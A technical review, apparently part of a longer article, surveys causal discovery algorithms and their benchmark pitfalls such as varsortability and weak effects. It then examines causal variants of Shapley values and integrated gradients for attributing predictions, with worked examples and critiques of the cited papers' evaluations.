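h(W) = 2(1 + (ab)²/2! + (ab)⁴/4! + …) − 2 = 2 cosh(ab) − 2

This is zero only if at least one of the two arrows is missing (a = 0 or b = 0). With a = b = 1 it is 1.09, and with b reduced to 0.1 it is 0.01. In larger graphs, the diagonal of the k-th power adds up all routes of k arrows that return to their starting point, and a DAG has no such routes. Squaring the entries prevents positive and negative routes from cancelling. Because h changes smoothly, an optimiser can start with cycles and gradually remove them, though it may stop at a graph that isn't the best. CASTLE later used the same idea in training predictors.

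Bello, Aragam and Ravikumar (2022), in *DAGMA*, replace h with

h(W) = −log det(sI − W∘W) + d log s

where s is a positive number. For the two-variable matrix with s = 1 this is −log(1 − a²b²), which is again zero only if a or b is zero. The formula works only while the eigenvalues of W∘W are smaller than s in size, which here means |ab| < 1. Outside that region it can miss cycles. If each of two variables affected itself with a squared weight of 2, the determinant would be (1 − 2)(1 − 2) = 1 and its logarithm zero. DAGMA therefore keeps W inside the region.

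DAGMA's log-determinant is more sensitive to long cycles than the NOTEARS function. NOTEARS divides the k-th power by k!, whereas the log-determinant with s = 1 divides it by k, so a weak cycle of ten arrows counts about 360,000 times more in DAGMA. Bello and colleagues also found the log-determinant about ten times faster to compute.

Both functions only exclude cycles, so the squared error determines the direction of each arrow, and the direction with the lowest error can be causally wrong. In the three-worlds example, the error variances under World A's graph add up to 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and every other ordering of the variables gives at least 3.5. If we ignore the penalty on weights, NOTEARS would therefore choose World A, even for a table from World B or C. That choice is justified if we know that the noise terms have equal variances, which is true only in World A.

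### Direction from non-Gaussian noise

LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model) infers causal direction from the shape of the noise distribution. For example, let X and N be independent fair coin tosses, each worth +1 or −1, and let Y = X + N. If we predict Y from X, the error is N, which is independent of X. If we predict X from Y, the best linear prediction is Y/2 and the error is (X − N)/2. This error is 0 when Y is 2 or −2, but 1 or −1 when Y is 0. It is uncorrelated with Y, but its size depends on Y, so it can't be independent noise and only X → Y fits the model.

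Gaussian noise removes this clue. A regression always leaves errors that are uncorrelated with its inputs, and jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are also independent. Every ordering of the variables therefore passes LiNGAM's test, so the test can't distinguish the three worlds. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) cites a proof that the graph can be identified under any noise distribution, including Gaussian, if the equations are strictly nonlinear and the noise is additive. LiNGAM, like PC and NOTEARS, also assumes that there are no hidden common causes.

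### Interventions, pretrained models and language models

An experiment can distinguish between causal graphs that independence tests cannot tell apart. In the three-worlds example, randomising Y would change only X₂ if the true graph is the chain X₁ → Y → X₂, only X₁ if it is the reversed chain, and both if it is the fork.

*Neural Causal Structure Discovery from Interventions* (Ke, Bilaniuk et al., 2023) describes a method that alternates between two phases. It first trains small neural networks on observational data to predict each variable from its supposed causes. It then samples graphs from its current estimate and raises the probability of arrows in graphs that better predict the data from interventions. The method doesn't require a record of which variable was intervened on. It picks the variable whose values have become hardest to predict, since an intervention replaces that variable's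 usual equation.

Like FADO, other recent methods train on many simulated SCMs, but they learn to return a causal graph rather than a list of effects. *FoundCause* (2026) presents one that also tries to detect hidden confounders. This method had the best average scores across 14 real and semi-synthetic benchmarks, but the best F1 score on only 3 of them. F1 combines precision, the share of returned arrows that are true, with recall, the share of true arrows that the method returns.

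Language models can supply background knowledge, such as that umbrellas don't cause rain, but on their own they suggest far too many arrows. In *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors*, Verma, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o about pairs of variables in Asia, a textbook network about lung disease with eight variables and eight arrows. GPT-4o found all eight arrows but suggested about 19 in total, a precision of 0.42. Their method therefore starts from an FCI graph and queries the language model only about the most informative edges.

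*CauScientist* (2026) tests another hybrid on Asia and three more standard networks, Cancer, Child and Alarm. A language model's training data may include the correct graphs for these networks, so good scores on them are weak evidence of how well the method would work on unfamiliar systems.

### Benchmarks that sorting can solve

Researchers usually test discovery methods on simulated data because they know the true graph. Reisach and colleagues found a serious flaw in this practice. In a typical simulation, each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, so variance tends to increase from cause to effect. They measured this with varsortability, the share of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. It averaged above 0.94 in their linear simulations, compared with the 0.5 expected by chance.

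They then wrote a deliberately naive method that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it, and it matched NOTEARS. When the data were standardised so that every variable had variance 1, NOTEARS did far worse and failed to recover even the equivalence class. Sorting by variance also worked in nonlinear simulations. On one type of graph, it got the effects of interventions wrong for an average of 7.7 pairs of variables, compared with 27.9 for a random order.

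This matters because variance depends on units, so real data may not have the same pattern. Suppose we record X₁ in World A in units ten times smaller, so that its values are ten times larger. The error variances for the true graph now add up to 102, while those for the fork X₁ ← Y → X₂ add up to 53. NOTEARS would therefore reverse the arrow between X₁ and Y, even though only the units have changed.

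Kaiser and Sipos (2021) demonstrated this in *Unsuitability of NOTEARS for Causal Graph Discovery*, using four variables and 1,000 rows of data. NOTEARS came close to the true graph on the original scale but reversed an arrow after standardisation, while LiNGAM found the right graph both times. When they multiplied one variable by increasingly large factors, up to 32, NOTEARS went from showing it only as a cause to showing it as an effect of other variables. They note that Zheng and colleagues had not claimed that their graphs were causal.

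*The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) puts numbers on this and other problems. The table shows how many edges one would have to add, delete or reverse to correct the output, for graphs with ten variables:

| Method | Standard simulation | Varying scales | Hidden confounders | Measurement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph | 24.8 | 27.8 | 26.5 | 28.6 |
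| PC | 15.0 | 15.0 | 19.3 | 23.6 |
| GES | 7.7 | 7.7 | 25.1 | 24.2 |
| NOTEARS | 1.3 | 13.4 | 9.4 | 11.1 |

NOTEARS loses nearly all of its lead over PC and falls behind GES when the variables are rescaled. It appears robust to hidden confounders and measurement error, but variance order may partly explain this too.

Standardising the data first makes the error variances in World A add up to 1.83 for all three graphs in the equivalence class, and a tie is the correct answer. But standardising doesn't remove every clue that simulation introduces. Reisach and colleagues show that correlations tend to grow along a simulated chain, as they do in World A, from 0.71 between X₁ and Y to 0.82 between Y and X₂. A method could exploit that pattern too. Reisach and colleagues recommend reporting varsortability and including the sorting method in every comparison, which is easy and would have exposed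 the problem earlier. On a real protein-signalling dataset, varsortability was 0.57, and the methods no longer ranked as they had in the simulations.

### Weak effects and wrong tests

PC and FCI avoid the problem of units but depend on a long series of independence tests, and *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* warns that one wrong result can affect the whole graph. Faltenbacher and colleagues give the example of a chain X → Y → Z in which each effect is 0.2 and each noise term has variance 1, so the correlation between X and Z is only 0.039. If the test misses this correlation, PC deletes the edge X – Z without conditioning on Y. It therefore treats Y as a collider and returns X → Y ← Z, with the arrow between Y and Z reversed.

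Faltenbacher and colleagues report that the test misses this correlation in most simulations even with 10,000 rows, which implies a very strict threshold. By the usual formula, a test at the 5% level would miss it about 75% of the time with 1,000 rows and about 2.5% of the time with 10,000.

The chain barely satisfies faithfulness. Learning from a finite sample requires a stronger condition, that every dependence in the graph is large enough to detect. *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2013 result by Uhler and colleagues that this condition fails for a large share of possible parameter values. Near-cancellation does not have measure zero, even though exact cancellation may, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reported. Glymour and colleagues concede that, under faithfulness alone, these algorithms have no error probabilities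 for finite samples.

One common check is the bootstrap. The analyst draws rows at random from the table, with replacement, until the new table is as long as the old one, then runs the algorithm again. After a few hundred repetitions, each arrow's frequency is the share of runs in which it appeared. For the weak chain with 1,000 rows, PC would typically return X → Y ← Z in some runs and an undirected X – Y – Z in others, a sign that its output is unstable.

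An arrow that appears with high frequency is stable, but it may still be wrong. After the change of units in World A, the wrong graph scores better than the true one (53 against 102, where lower is better), so NOTEARS would return the reversed arrow in practically every run. The bootstrap measures error from a limited sample and can't detect a false assumption that every run shares.

Faltenbacher and colleagues propose a check that can detect some false assumptions by comparing the result of each test that PC ran with what the finished graph implies. In one of their examples, two routes from X to Y cancel. PC finds X and Y independent but returns a graph that connects them, and the mismatch exposes the error. Repeating the check on subsets of the data can help show whether a mismatch comes from a small sample or a violated assumption. However, the weak chain passes the basic version of this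 check because PC never tests X and Z again after deleting their edge. Also testing them given Y would reveal the contradiction.

### Results on real data

The broadest recent comparison is by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArena*, who tested 18 methods on 1,200 simulated systems and 13 real datasets with published graphs. The simulations include random SCMs, everyday processes such as a household's response to wildfire smoke, and systems built around scientific formulas. These are the F1 scores, from observational data only, of three pretrained methods:

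| Method | Random SCMs | Everyday processes | Scientific formulas | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| TabCausal | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| CDFM | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

The methods rank in the opposite order on real data from their order on random SCMs. Li and colleagues suspect that some pretrained methods score well on simulations because their training systems resemble the test systems. The last column is only a rough guide, because scores on real data vary a lot between datasets and the published graphs are partly expert opinion.

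Older methods varied widely in simulation. On random SCMs, GIES, a version of GES that can also use interventions, scored 0.48, ahead of CDFM. PC scored 0.31. NOTEARS scored 0.28, the same as a control that puts the variables in random order and regresses each on those before it, though NOTEARS made far fewer errors in total because the control returns many more arrows. In a separate test with 30 variables, more data helped little beyond 1,000 rows: FoundCause scored 0.43 with 100 rows, 0.64 with 1,000 and 0.66 with 10,000. Replacing a fifth of the rows with data from interventions modestly improved some methods and did not improve others.

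Jonnalagedda and colleagues tested discovery methods in a harder setting and looked for the reasons they failed. They followed 2,901 American companies over 31 quarters, tracking 71 types of corporate action and 11 items from financial statements. Three annotators judged which actions directly affect which items, and labelled 222 pairs direct and 429 not direct. The score is the probability that a method ranks a direct pair above one that is not direct for the same action, so guessing gives 0.5. Simple lagged correlation scored 0.82, while discovery methods scored between 0.53 and 0.70, even though the researchers had used the labels to choose each method's best configuration.

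Part of that gap arises because some financial items count as direct effects of many actions and others of almost none. When Jonnalagedda and colleagues removed the effect of this imbalance, correlation scored 0.64 and the best discovery method 0.58, a difference within the margin of error. A variant of FCI put no causal arrows on any of the direct pairs in 32 runs. It marked almost every edge it kept as bidirected (↔), which the researchers attribute to the small conditioning sets they were limited to rather than to real hidden confounders.

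Rare events explain some of the failures. Detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation would take about 752 occurrences of an action, and 40 of the 71 actions had fewer. But the tests also did worse when Jonnalagedda and colleagues gave them information that no discovery algorithm has. For items that measure flows, such as net income, the researchers conditioned on the other direct causes in the annotators' graph. If that graph were complete and the assumptions held, this should have separated the direct pairs from the rest, but the score fell from 0.65 to 0.53. Companies often take several actions in the same quarter, so conditioning on the others hid real effects, while most of the associations that the annotators had judged indirect remained. The annotators may have missed some causes, and they agreed unanimously on only 95 of the 222 direct pairs.

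## Dividing credit among inputs that affect one another

A causal graph of the inputs does not by itself explain a prediction, whether an expert drew it or an algorithm learned it. Suppose a lender's score rises with income and savings, and income affects savings. If an applicant with high income and high savings gets a high score, income raised it both directly and by making the savings possible. How much of the credit for the savings should go to income? Several newer attribution methods use the graph to divide this credit, and their results differ from those of methods that ignore it.

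### The Shapley value

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The members join one at a time, and each receives the amount that joining adds to the team's earnings. That amount depends on who joined earlier, so the rule averages it over every possible order. In attribution, the inputs are the members, and the earnings are the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

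Write v(S) for the average prediction when only the inputs in the set S are known. With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs there are only two orders, and the formula becomes

φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

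The trouble is in v. A network can't run with an input missing, so someone has to choose what to put in its place. Take the predictor (X₁ + X₂)/2, which was the best predictor in all three worlds discussed earlier, and a case where both inputs equal 1. Both inputs average 0, so the prediction is 1, the average prediction is 0, and there is 1 unit of credit to divide. Suppose also that X₁ affects X₂, as in World B. There are four common rules:

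- The marginal rule draws the missing input from its usual distribution and ignores the known one. The missing input then averages 0.
- The conditional rule draws it from cases in which the known input has its actual value. X₂ averages 1 among cases with X₁ = 1, and X₁ averages 1/3 among cases with X₂ = 1.
- The causal rule draws it from the distribution that follows an intervention on the known input. Setting X₁ to 1 raises X₂ to 1 on average, but setting X₂ to 1 leaves X₁ at 0.
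- The asymmetric rule uses only orders in which causes come before their effects, which here means X₁ first.

| Rule | v({1}) | v({2}) | Score of X₁ | Score of X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Conditional | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Causal | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Asymmetric | 1 | not needed | 1 | 0 |

For example, the causal score of X₁ is ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1/2) = 3/4. The scores in every row add up to 1 because the steps, in any order, lead from v(∅) to the full prediction. A correct total is therefore not evidence that a rule is right.

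World A gives the same table. There, X₁ affects Y and Y affects X₂, so setting X₁ to 1 still raises X₂ to 1 on average, and setting X₂ still does not change X₁. But the effect of X₂ on Y is 0 in World A and 1/2 in World B. The causal score of 1/4 must therefore describe the prediction Ŷ rather than Y.

A variant called the do-Shapley value does concern the outcome, because it replaces the average prediction under an intervention with the average of Y (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*). This gives scores of (1, 0) in World A and (3/4, 1/4) in World B. But to compute it we need to know how Y responds to interventions, which we can't determine from the predictor.

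### The dispute over missing inputs

The original theory behind SHAP used the conditional rule. Because conditional averages are hard to compute, the software approximated them with marginal ones, on the assumption that the inputs were roughly independent. Other researchers then tried to improve the software with better estimates of the conditional averages. Janzing and colleagues objected that the theory was wrong to use conditional averages and that the software's marginal averages were correct.

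Their main example is a function that returns X₁ and ignores X₂, where the two inputs are fair coins that always match. When both show 1, the prediction is 1/2 above average. The conditional rule gives each input a score of 1/4, crediting X₂ because knowing it reveals X₁. The marginal rule gives 1/2 to X₁ and 0 to X₂.

This is consistent with the well-known property that an input which contributes nothing has a Shapley value of zero, because, as Janzing and colleagues point out, the property holds for v rather than for the program. Under the conditional rule, learning the value of X₂ changes the average prediction, so X₂ contributes to v even though the program would return the same answer without it.

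Their positive argument starts from the ability to overwrite some of a program's inputs and leave the rest alone. The rest then keep their usual joint distribution, as under the marginal rule. On this view, marginal scores are already the causal scores for the model.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues had also treated the network as the causal system in their 2019 paper *Neural Network Attributions*. They defined the causal effect of an input neuron as the average output when that neuron is set to a given value, minus a baseline that averages this quantity over the neuron's possible values. They assumed that input neurons do not cause one another. Reddy and colleagues later extended the approach to indirect effects, in which one input changes the output through another. These papers are now mainly of historical interest, but the disagreement over indirect effects has continued in work on Shapley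 values.

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear functions, using simulated Gaussian data and smartphone motion data. They defined an input's correct score as its coefficient times its difference from its mean, and marginal scores came closer to this than conditional scores did. For a linear function, though, that quantity is the marginal score, so the experiments show that the software computes marginal scores accurately but can't show that they are the right scores to compute.

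In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) argue instead that people want explanations that reflect how features behave in the world, and that marginal scores miss root causes whose influence passes through other inputs. One of their examples is a model that predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature and ignores the season. The marginal explanation is the same for two 13-degree days, one in autumn and one in winter, although 13 degrees is cool for autumn and warm for winter.

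To put numbers on this, suppose that the model predicts 10 more rentals for each extra degree, and that the average temperature is 11 degrees over the year, 15 in autumn and 5 in winter. The prediction for both days is 20 rentals above average, which the rules divide as follows:

| Rule | Day | Season | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Either | 0 | +20 |
| Causal | Autumn | +20 | 0 |
| Causal | Winter | −30 | +50 |
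| Asymmetric | Autumn | +40 | −20 |
| Asymmetric | Winter | −60 | +80 |

The asymmetric scores are the easiest to explain: autumn adds 40 rentals, and the day being cool for autumn subtracts 20. The causal scores average these values with those from the reverse order, in which the temperature comes first and the season adds nothing. On the autumn day, this gives the temperature a score of zero, even though it is the only input the model uses. That result is arithmetically correct but hard to explain. Heskes and colleagues say that the better choice between the two rules depends on context, and they cite evidence that people tend to credit the root cause in a chain of events.

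Frye, Rowat and Feige introduced asymmetric scores with the conditional rule for missing inputs. Heskes and colleagues share their aim but prefer to put the causal knowledge into the interventions. They compare the rules on a model that reads only X₂. The table shows how much of the indirect effect each rule credits to the unused input X₁, depending on why the two inputs are associated:

| Reason for the association | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric conditional | Asymmetric causal |
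|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ affects X₂ | none | half | half | all | all |
| X₂ affects X₁ | none | half | none | none | none |
| Hidden common cause | none | half | none | half | none |
| Each affects the other | none | half | half | half | half |

The conditional column is the same in every row, so it can't reflect causal structure. The causal columns satisfy a modified version of the rule about unused inputs, in which an input scores zero if it affects the prediction neither directly nor through other inputs. Frye and colleagues' version violates even this rule when there is a hidden common cause.

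Asymmetric scores have another weakness, which Heskes and colleagues illustrate with a function that returns 1 when two fair coins differ. When they do differ, each coin scores 1/4. Adding an arrow of strength zero from the first coin to the second changes neither the coins nor the function, but the asymmetric scores become 0 and 1/2, because the first coin must now be counted first and knowing it alone doesn't change the expected output.

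Most of this dispute goes away once we ask what experiment would test each score. One tests a marginal score by overwriting fields and running the program. An auditor of the lender's program needs this score, and would consider a positive score on an unused field an error. One tests a causal score by changing something in an applicant's life and letting the other features respond. The applicant needs this score, and could be badly misled by a score of zero on a root cause. Conditional scores describe how someone's expectation of the prediction would change if they learned a feature's value, which concerns information rather than either kind of intervention.

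The two sides also need different evidence. Marginal scores require only the program and a sample of inputs, but causal scores require a graph. The three graphs below all fit the same observational data on X₁ and X₂, and they divide the same prediction differently:

| Assumed graph | Causal scores (X₁, X₂) | Asymmetric causal scores (X₁, X₂) |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ → X₂ | 3/4, 1/4 | 1, 0 |
| X₂ → X₁ | 5/12, 7/12 | 1/3, 2/3 |
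| Hidden common cause only | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

If the inputs are Gaussian, as in the three worlds, someone who picked the wrong row could not detect the mistake from the data or the scores.

### Causal SHAP

Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, try to remove the need for an expert's graph by learning one from the data. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the PC algorithm on the inputs and the outcome.
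2. Estimate the effect along each arrow by regression. Where PC leaves a direction open, average the effects over the graphs in the equivalence class. This procedure is called IDA, for "intervention calculus when the DAG is absent".
3. Compute causal Shapley values, filling in each missing input from its causes by linear regression with Gaussian noise.
4. Multiply each value by a weight that reflects the input's estimated effect on the outcome, and rescale the results so that they add up to the prediction minus its average.

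The weight of input i is

γᵢ = |Wᵢ| / Σⱼ |Wⱼ|

where Wᵢ multiplies the effects along each directed path from i to Y and adds up the paths.

This method differs considerably from ordinary causal Shapley values because its weights concern the outcome Y, while the values they multiply concern the prediction Ŷ. With the true graphs and effects, World A has weights (1, 0) and final scores (1, 0), and World B has weights (2/3, 1/3) and final scores (6/7, 1/7). The formula therefore separates the two worlds, but its scores are not effects on either Y or Ŷ.

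Mixing the two systems can hide what a model does. Suppose that a model in World A returns X₂ and doesn't use X₁. Given the true graph, Causal SHAP still gives all the credit to X₁ and none to X₂. In the commuter example, it would give the apologetic text message a score of zero even if the network relied on it, because the message doesn't cause lateness. An auditor checking whether information about the outcome had leaked into the inputs would wrongly conclude that it hadn't.

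The method also can't reliably separate Worlds A and B in practice, because it has to learn the graph from tables that look the same. PC returns the same equivalence class of three graphs for both worlds. Averaging the effects on Y over that class gives 1/3 for X₁ and 2/9 for X₂, so the weights are 3/5 and 2/5, which are wrong in both worlds.

Ng and colleagues tested the method on two simulated datasets. In one, smoking and stress affect both the risk of lung cancer and coffee drinking, and coffee has no effect on the risk. PC recovered the right graph. For reference scores, the researchers ran SHAP on smoking and stress alone:

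| Input | Reference | Causal SHAP | Kernel SHAP | Asymmetric Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 5.22 | 5.35 | 3.24 | 5.94 |
| Stress | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 1.91 |
| Coffee | left out | 0.00 | 1.95 | −0.08 |

Kernel SHAP is a standard version of SHAP that treats the inputs as independent. Causal SHAP came much closer to the reference values than the other methods did. The published error figures for these methods are labelled as root mean squared errors but are sums of squared errors. The recalculated root mean squared error for smoking and stress is 0.09 for Causal SHAP and 1.40 for Kernel SHAP, so Causal SHAP still ranks ahead of Kernel SHAP. In the second simulation, about heart disease, Causal SHAP again had the lowest error, but it assigned sleep duration a value of 2.24, while the reference value was 3.64.

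These references favour the method, since leaving coffee out of the reference model guarantees that coffee gets no credit. They also provide little information about a model that does use coffee to predict.

The real datasets had no known true graph to compare with, so Ng and colleagues used an insertion test. They added inputs to a model in order of their scores and measured how quickly its predictions improved. On data about irritable bowel syndrome, Causal SHAP reached an AUROC (the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.8594, against 0.8589 for the conditional rule. On colorectal cancer it reached 0.6271, against 0.6263 for Kernel SHAP. The standard deviations over five runs were around 0.02, so these gains are negligible. A method can also do well on this test by giving high scores to useful predictors that are not causes, such as symptoms of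 the disease.

Ng and colleagues assume that there are no hidden variables, and they did not test the method with a wrong graph. Under the formula, if PC misses the only path from an input to the outcome, the input's weight is zero and so is its score, however strongly the model relies on it. PC often misses weak effects in small samples, so this could easily happen with the 294 training cases in the bowel syndrome data. If PC wrongly adds a path, an input gets credit when it should get none by the method's own standard.

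### Edge interventions

Sun and colleagues assume that the graph is known and look for a fairer way to use it. They object that the causal rule sets X₂ to its actual value, which mixes what X₂ inherited from X₁ with what is new in X₂. Asymmetric scores avoid this, but they never add X₁ after X₂, so X₁ can't get credit for gains that depend on having both.

Their method, DAG-SHAP, divides credit among arrows instead of inputs. An intervention on an arrow fixes the value that passes along it and leaves the input's other outgoing arrows alone. For X₁ → X₂ with both inputs feeding into the prediction, there are three arrows:

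```
e₁: X₁ → X₂
e₂: X₁ → Ŷ
e₃: X₂ → Ŷ
```

An arrow into X₂ must come before an arrow out of it, so e₁ must come before e₃. This leaves three orders: e₁e₂e₃, e₁e₃e₂ and e₂e₁e₃. DAG-SHAP averages each arrow's contribution over these orders, then gives each input the total for its outgoing arrows.

For the linear predictor (X₁ + X₂)/2 at (1, 1), e₁ and e₂ get 1/2 each and e₃ gets nothing. The scores of the inputs are (1, 0), the same as under the asymmetric rule. The two methods differ only when inputs interact. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with the product Ŷ = X₁X₂, where X₂ is X₁ times a random number between 0 and 1. The input is (1, 1), and X₁ is 0 in the baseline:

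| Order | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₁, e₂, e₃ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| e₁, e₃, e₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| e₂, e₁, e₃ | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

X₁ therefore gets 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3 and X₂ gets 1/3, while the asymmetric rule gives them 1/2 each. The results differ because, in the second order, the direct arrow from X₁ comes last, when X₂ is already in place, and receives the whole gain.

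Another example from Sun and colleagues is less convincing. The outcome is the larger of X₁ and X₂, where X₁ is a random number between 0 and 1, and X₂ is X₁ plus another random number between 0 and 1. When X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2, the causal rule gives them scores of 3/4 and 5/4, and DAG-SHAP gives 3/2 and 1/2. Sun and colleagues consider the DAG-SHAP scores more reasonable because X₁ also affects X₂. But they use a baseline of zero, and the average output is 1. If they used the average as the baseline, as they do elsewhere, DAG-SHAP would give each input 1/2. The asymmetric rule gives the same scores as DAG-SHAP with either baseline, so this example gives no reason to credit arrows rather than inputs.

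They then compared five methods on one simulated and two real datasets. The table shows the average absolute error for neural networks:

| Method | Simulated | Census income | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-SHAP | 6.84 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Marginal | 19.80 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Conditional | 31.02 | 0.61 | 2.44 |
| Causal | 58.75 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Asymmetric | 78.92 | 0.63 | 1.76 |

DAG-SHAP has the lowest error in every comparison, but largely because of how the benchmark defines "correct" scores. To compute those scores, Sun and colleagues split each input with several outgoing arrows into one copy per arrow, applied asymmetric scores to the enlarged graph, and added up the scores of the copies. This procedure is very close to the definition of DAG-SHAP. The low errors therefore confirm that the sampling algorithm works and that the other methods compute something else, but they aren't independent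 evidence that the scores are right.

The benchmark also uses the same graph as the method, so a mistake in the graph would affect both and leave the error low. Sun and colleagues report no test with a wrong graph. In the linear example, reversing the arrow between the inputs changes the DAG-SHAP scores from (1, 0) to (1/3, 2/3), as it does for the asymmetric rule. Speed is less of a concern, since explaining one prediction with 100 inputs and 200 arrows took 57.5 seconds on 128 parallel threads.

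### Causal integrated gradients

Shapley methods become expensive with thousands of inputs, because the number of sets S doubles with each new input. Integrated gradients are a much cheaper alternative. They start from a baseline input b, move in a straight line to the actual input x, and add up how much each input changes the prediction along the way:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The scores add up to f(x) − f(b). Like marginal Shapley values, they include only direct effects.

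Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, add the indirect ones. They write each input as a part that its causes account for plus a remainder:

xᵢ = cᵢ(causes of xᵢ) + hᵢ(α)

In practice a second model, the surrogate, learns cᵢ by predicting each input from its causes in the supplied graph. By the chain rule, the score then splits into two terms:

Rᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(∂xᵢ/∂α) dα + Σⱼ ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xⱼ)(∂xⱼ/∂xᵢ)(dxᵢ/dα) dα

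The first term is the direct effect. It counts only the movement in xᵢ that the causes of xᵢ don't explain, measured by ∂xᵢ/∂α. The second term is the indirect effect. It sums over the inputs j that i affects directly and uses the whole movement dxᵢ/dα.

The function is again (X₁ + X₂)/2, with X₁ → X₂, a baseline of zero and the input (1, 3). Given X₁ = 1, we would expect X₂ to be 1, so the remainder is 3 − 1 = 2. X₁ gets 1/2 directly and 1/2 through X₂, for a total of 1, and X₂ gets 1/2 × 2 = 1. Ordinary integrated gradients would give scores of (1/2, 3/2). At (1, 1), the remainder is zero and the causal scores are (1, 0), as under the asymmetric rule.

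The formula above accounts for effects only one arrow upstream. If X₁ affects X₂, X₂ affects X₃ and the model uses only X₃, then X₂ gets the indirect credit and X₁ gets none. A second-order version adds a term for two arrows, but the current software has no higher-order terms. A root cause three arrows away from the only input the model uses would therefore still score zero.

Michiels and colleagues deliberately give up the rule about unused inputs. They call their method "true to the data rather than to the model", and it isn't meant for finding a model's quirks. "True to the data" slightly overstates this, because the method follows the supplied relations among the inputs but takes the relation between the inputs and the outcome from the predictor. In World A, the scores at (1, 3) are therefore still 1 and 1, although X₂ has no effect on the outcome there.

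They evaluated it in three settings. The first used simulated systems with 100 to 1,000 inputs. For each input, they computed how much the model's prediction truly changed when that input was set to its actual value instead of the baseline, with the other root causes (inputs that no other input affects) held at their values. They then compared each method's ranking of the inputs with the ranking by true effect. Among root causes, causal integrated gradients had a nearly perfect rank correlation with the true effects. Causal Shapley values scored slightly lower, and ordinary integrated gradients and conditional scores scored much lower. Causal integrated gradients took minutes to run, while the Shapley methods took hours.

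Both causal methods received the true equations in this test, but a surrogate learned from data did almost as well. The Shapley methods had to use fewer samples on the larger systems, which probably made them somewhat less accurate. A bigger limitation is that the simulated outcome was always a function of the inputs, so the test never covers the situation in World A, where an input is a consequence of the outcome.

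The second setting was a simulation of developing cells with 2,548 genes, including 48 for transcription factors, which are proteins that switch other genes on or off. The researchers trained a neural network to predict how far along in the simulation each cell was, then checked whether the top-ranked genes were the transcription factors that drive development. The best version of the method scored 97.8 on a scale where a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. It ranked the right factors highly in all six stages of development. DeepSHAP, a fast Shapley approximation for neural networks, did so in two stages, and ordinary integrated gradients did so in none.

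The driving factors sit near the top of the graph, but Michiels and colleagues argue that the method doesn't simply copy it. The graph was the same for every cell, while the scores picked out different factors at different stages. This shows that the scores depend on the cell as well as the graph, but not how much of the 97.8 comes from each.

The third setting used real blood cells, some of them treated with interferon-β, a protein involved in the response to viruses. A network predicted from 6,941 genes whether a cell had been treated. No true causal graph exists for these genes, so Michiels and colleagues built one from a curated database, removing 399 of 12,136 arrows to eliminate cycles. They compared the scores with a list of transcription factors that a separate method had identified as responding to the treatment. Those factors stood out two to three times as strongly in the new ranking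 as in the rankings from DeepSHAP and ordinary integrated gradients.

The older methods did far better at finding genes whose activity changed with treatment, which made up 94% to 100% of their top ten, compared with 34% to 52% for the new method. Michiels and colleagues explain that regulators often change little, even when they drive large changes in other genes. That is plausible, but both the supplied graph and the separate method place transcription factors upstream of their targets, so the comparison was likely to favour a method that moves credit upstream.

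The network was trained to predict Y, whether a cell had been treated. The experimenters decided which cells to treat, so no gene could have affected Y, and the genes predicted treatment because treatment had changed them. The scores may still help biologists find the regulators that pass the signal on, but a high score can't mean that a gene caused Y.

Unlike the other two papers, this one includes tests with a wrong graph. In the simulation of developing cells, Michiels and colleagues damaged the part of the graph that contains the driving factors and measured the same score, which was 97.8 with the correct graph:

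| Damage | 25% of arrows | 50% of arrows | 75% of arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| False arrows added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |
| True arrows removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| True arrows reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |

Reversing arrows in the causal graph did by far the most harm, which is worrying because observational data often don't determine their direction. Errors in the graph among genes that play no part in development made little difference.

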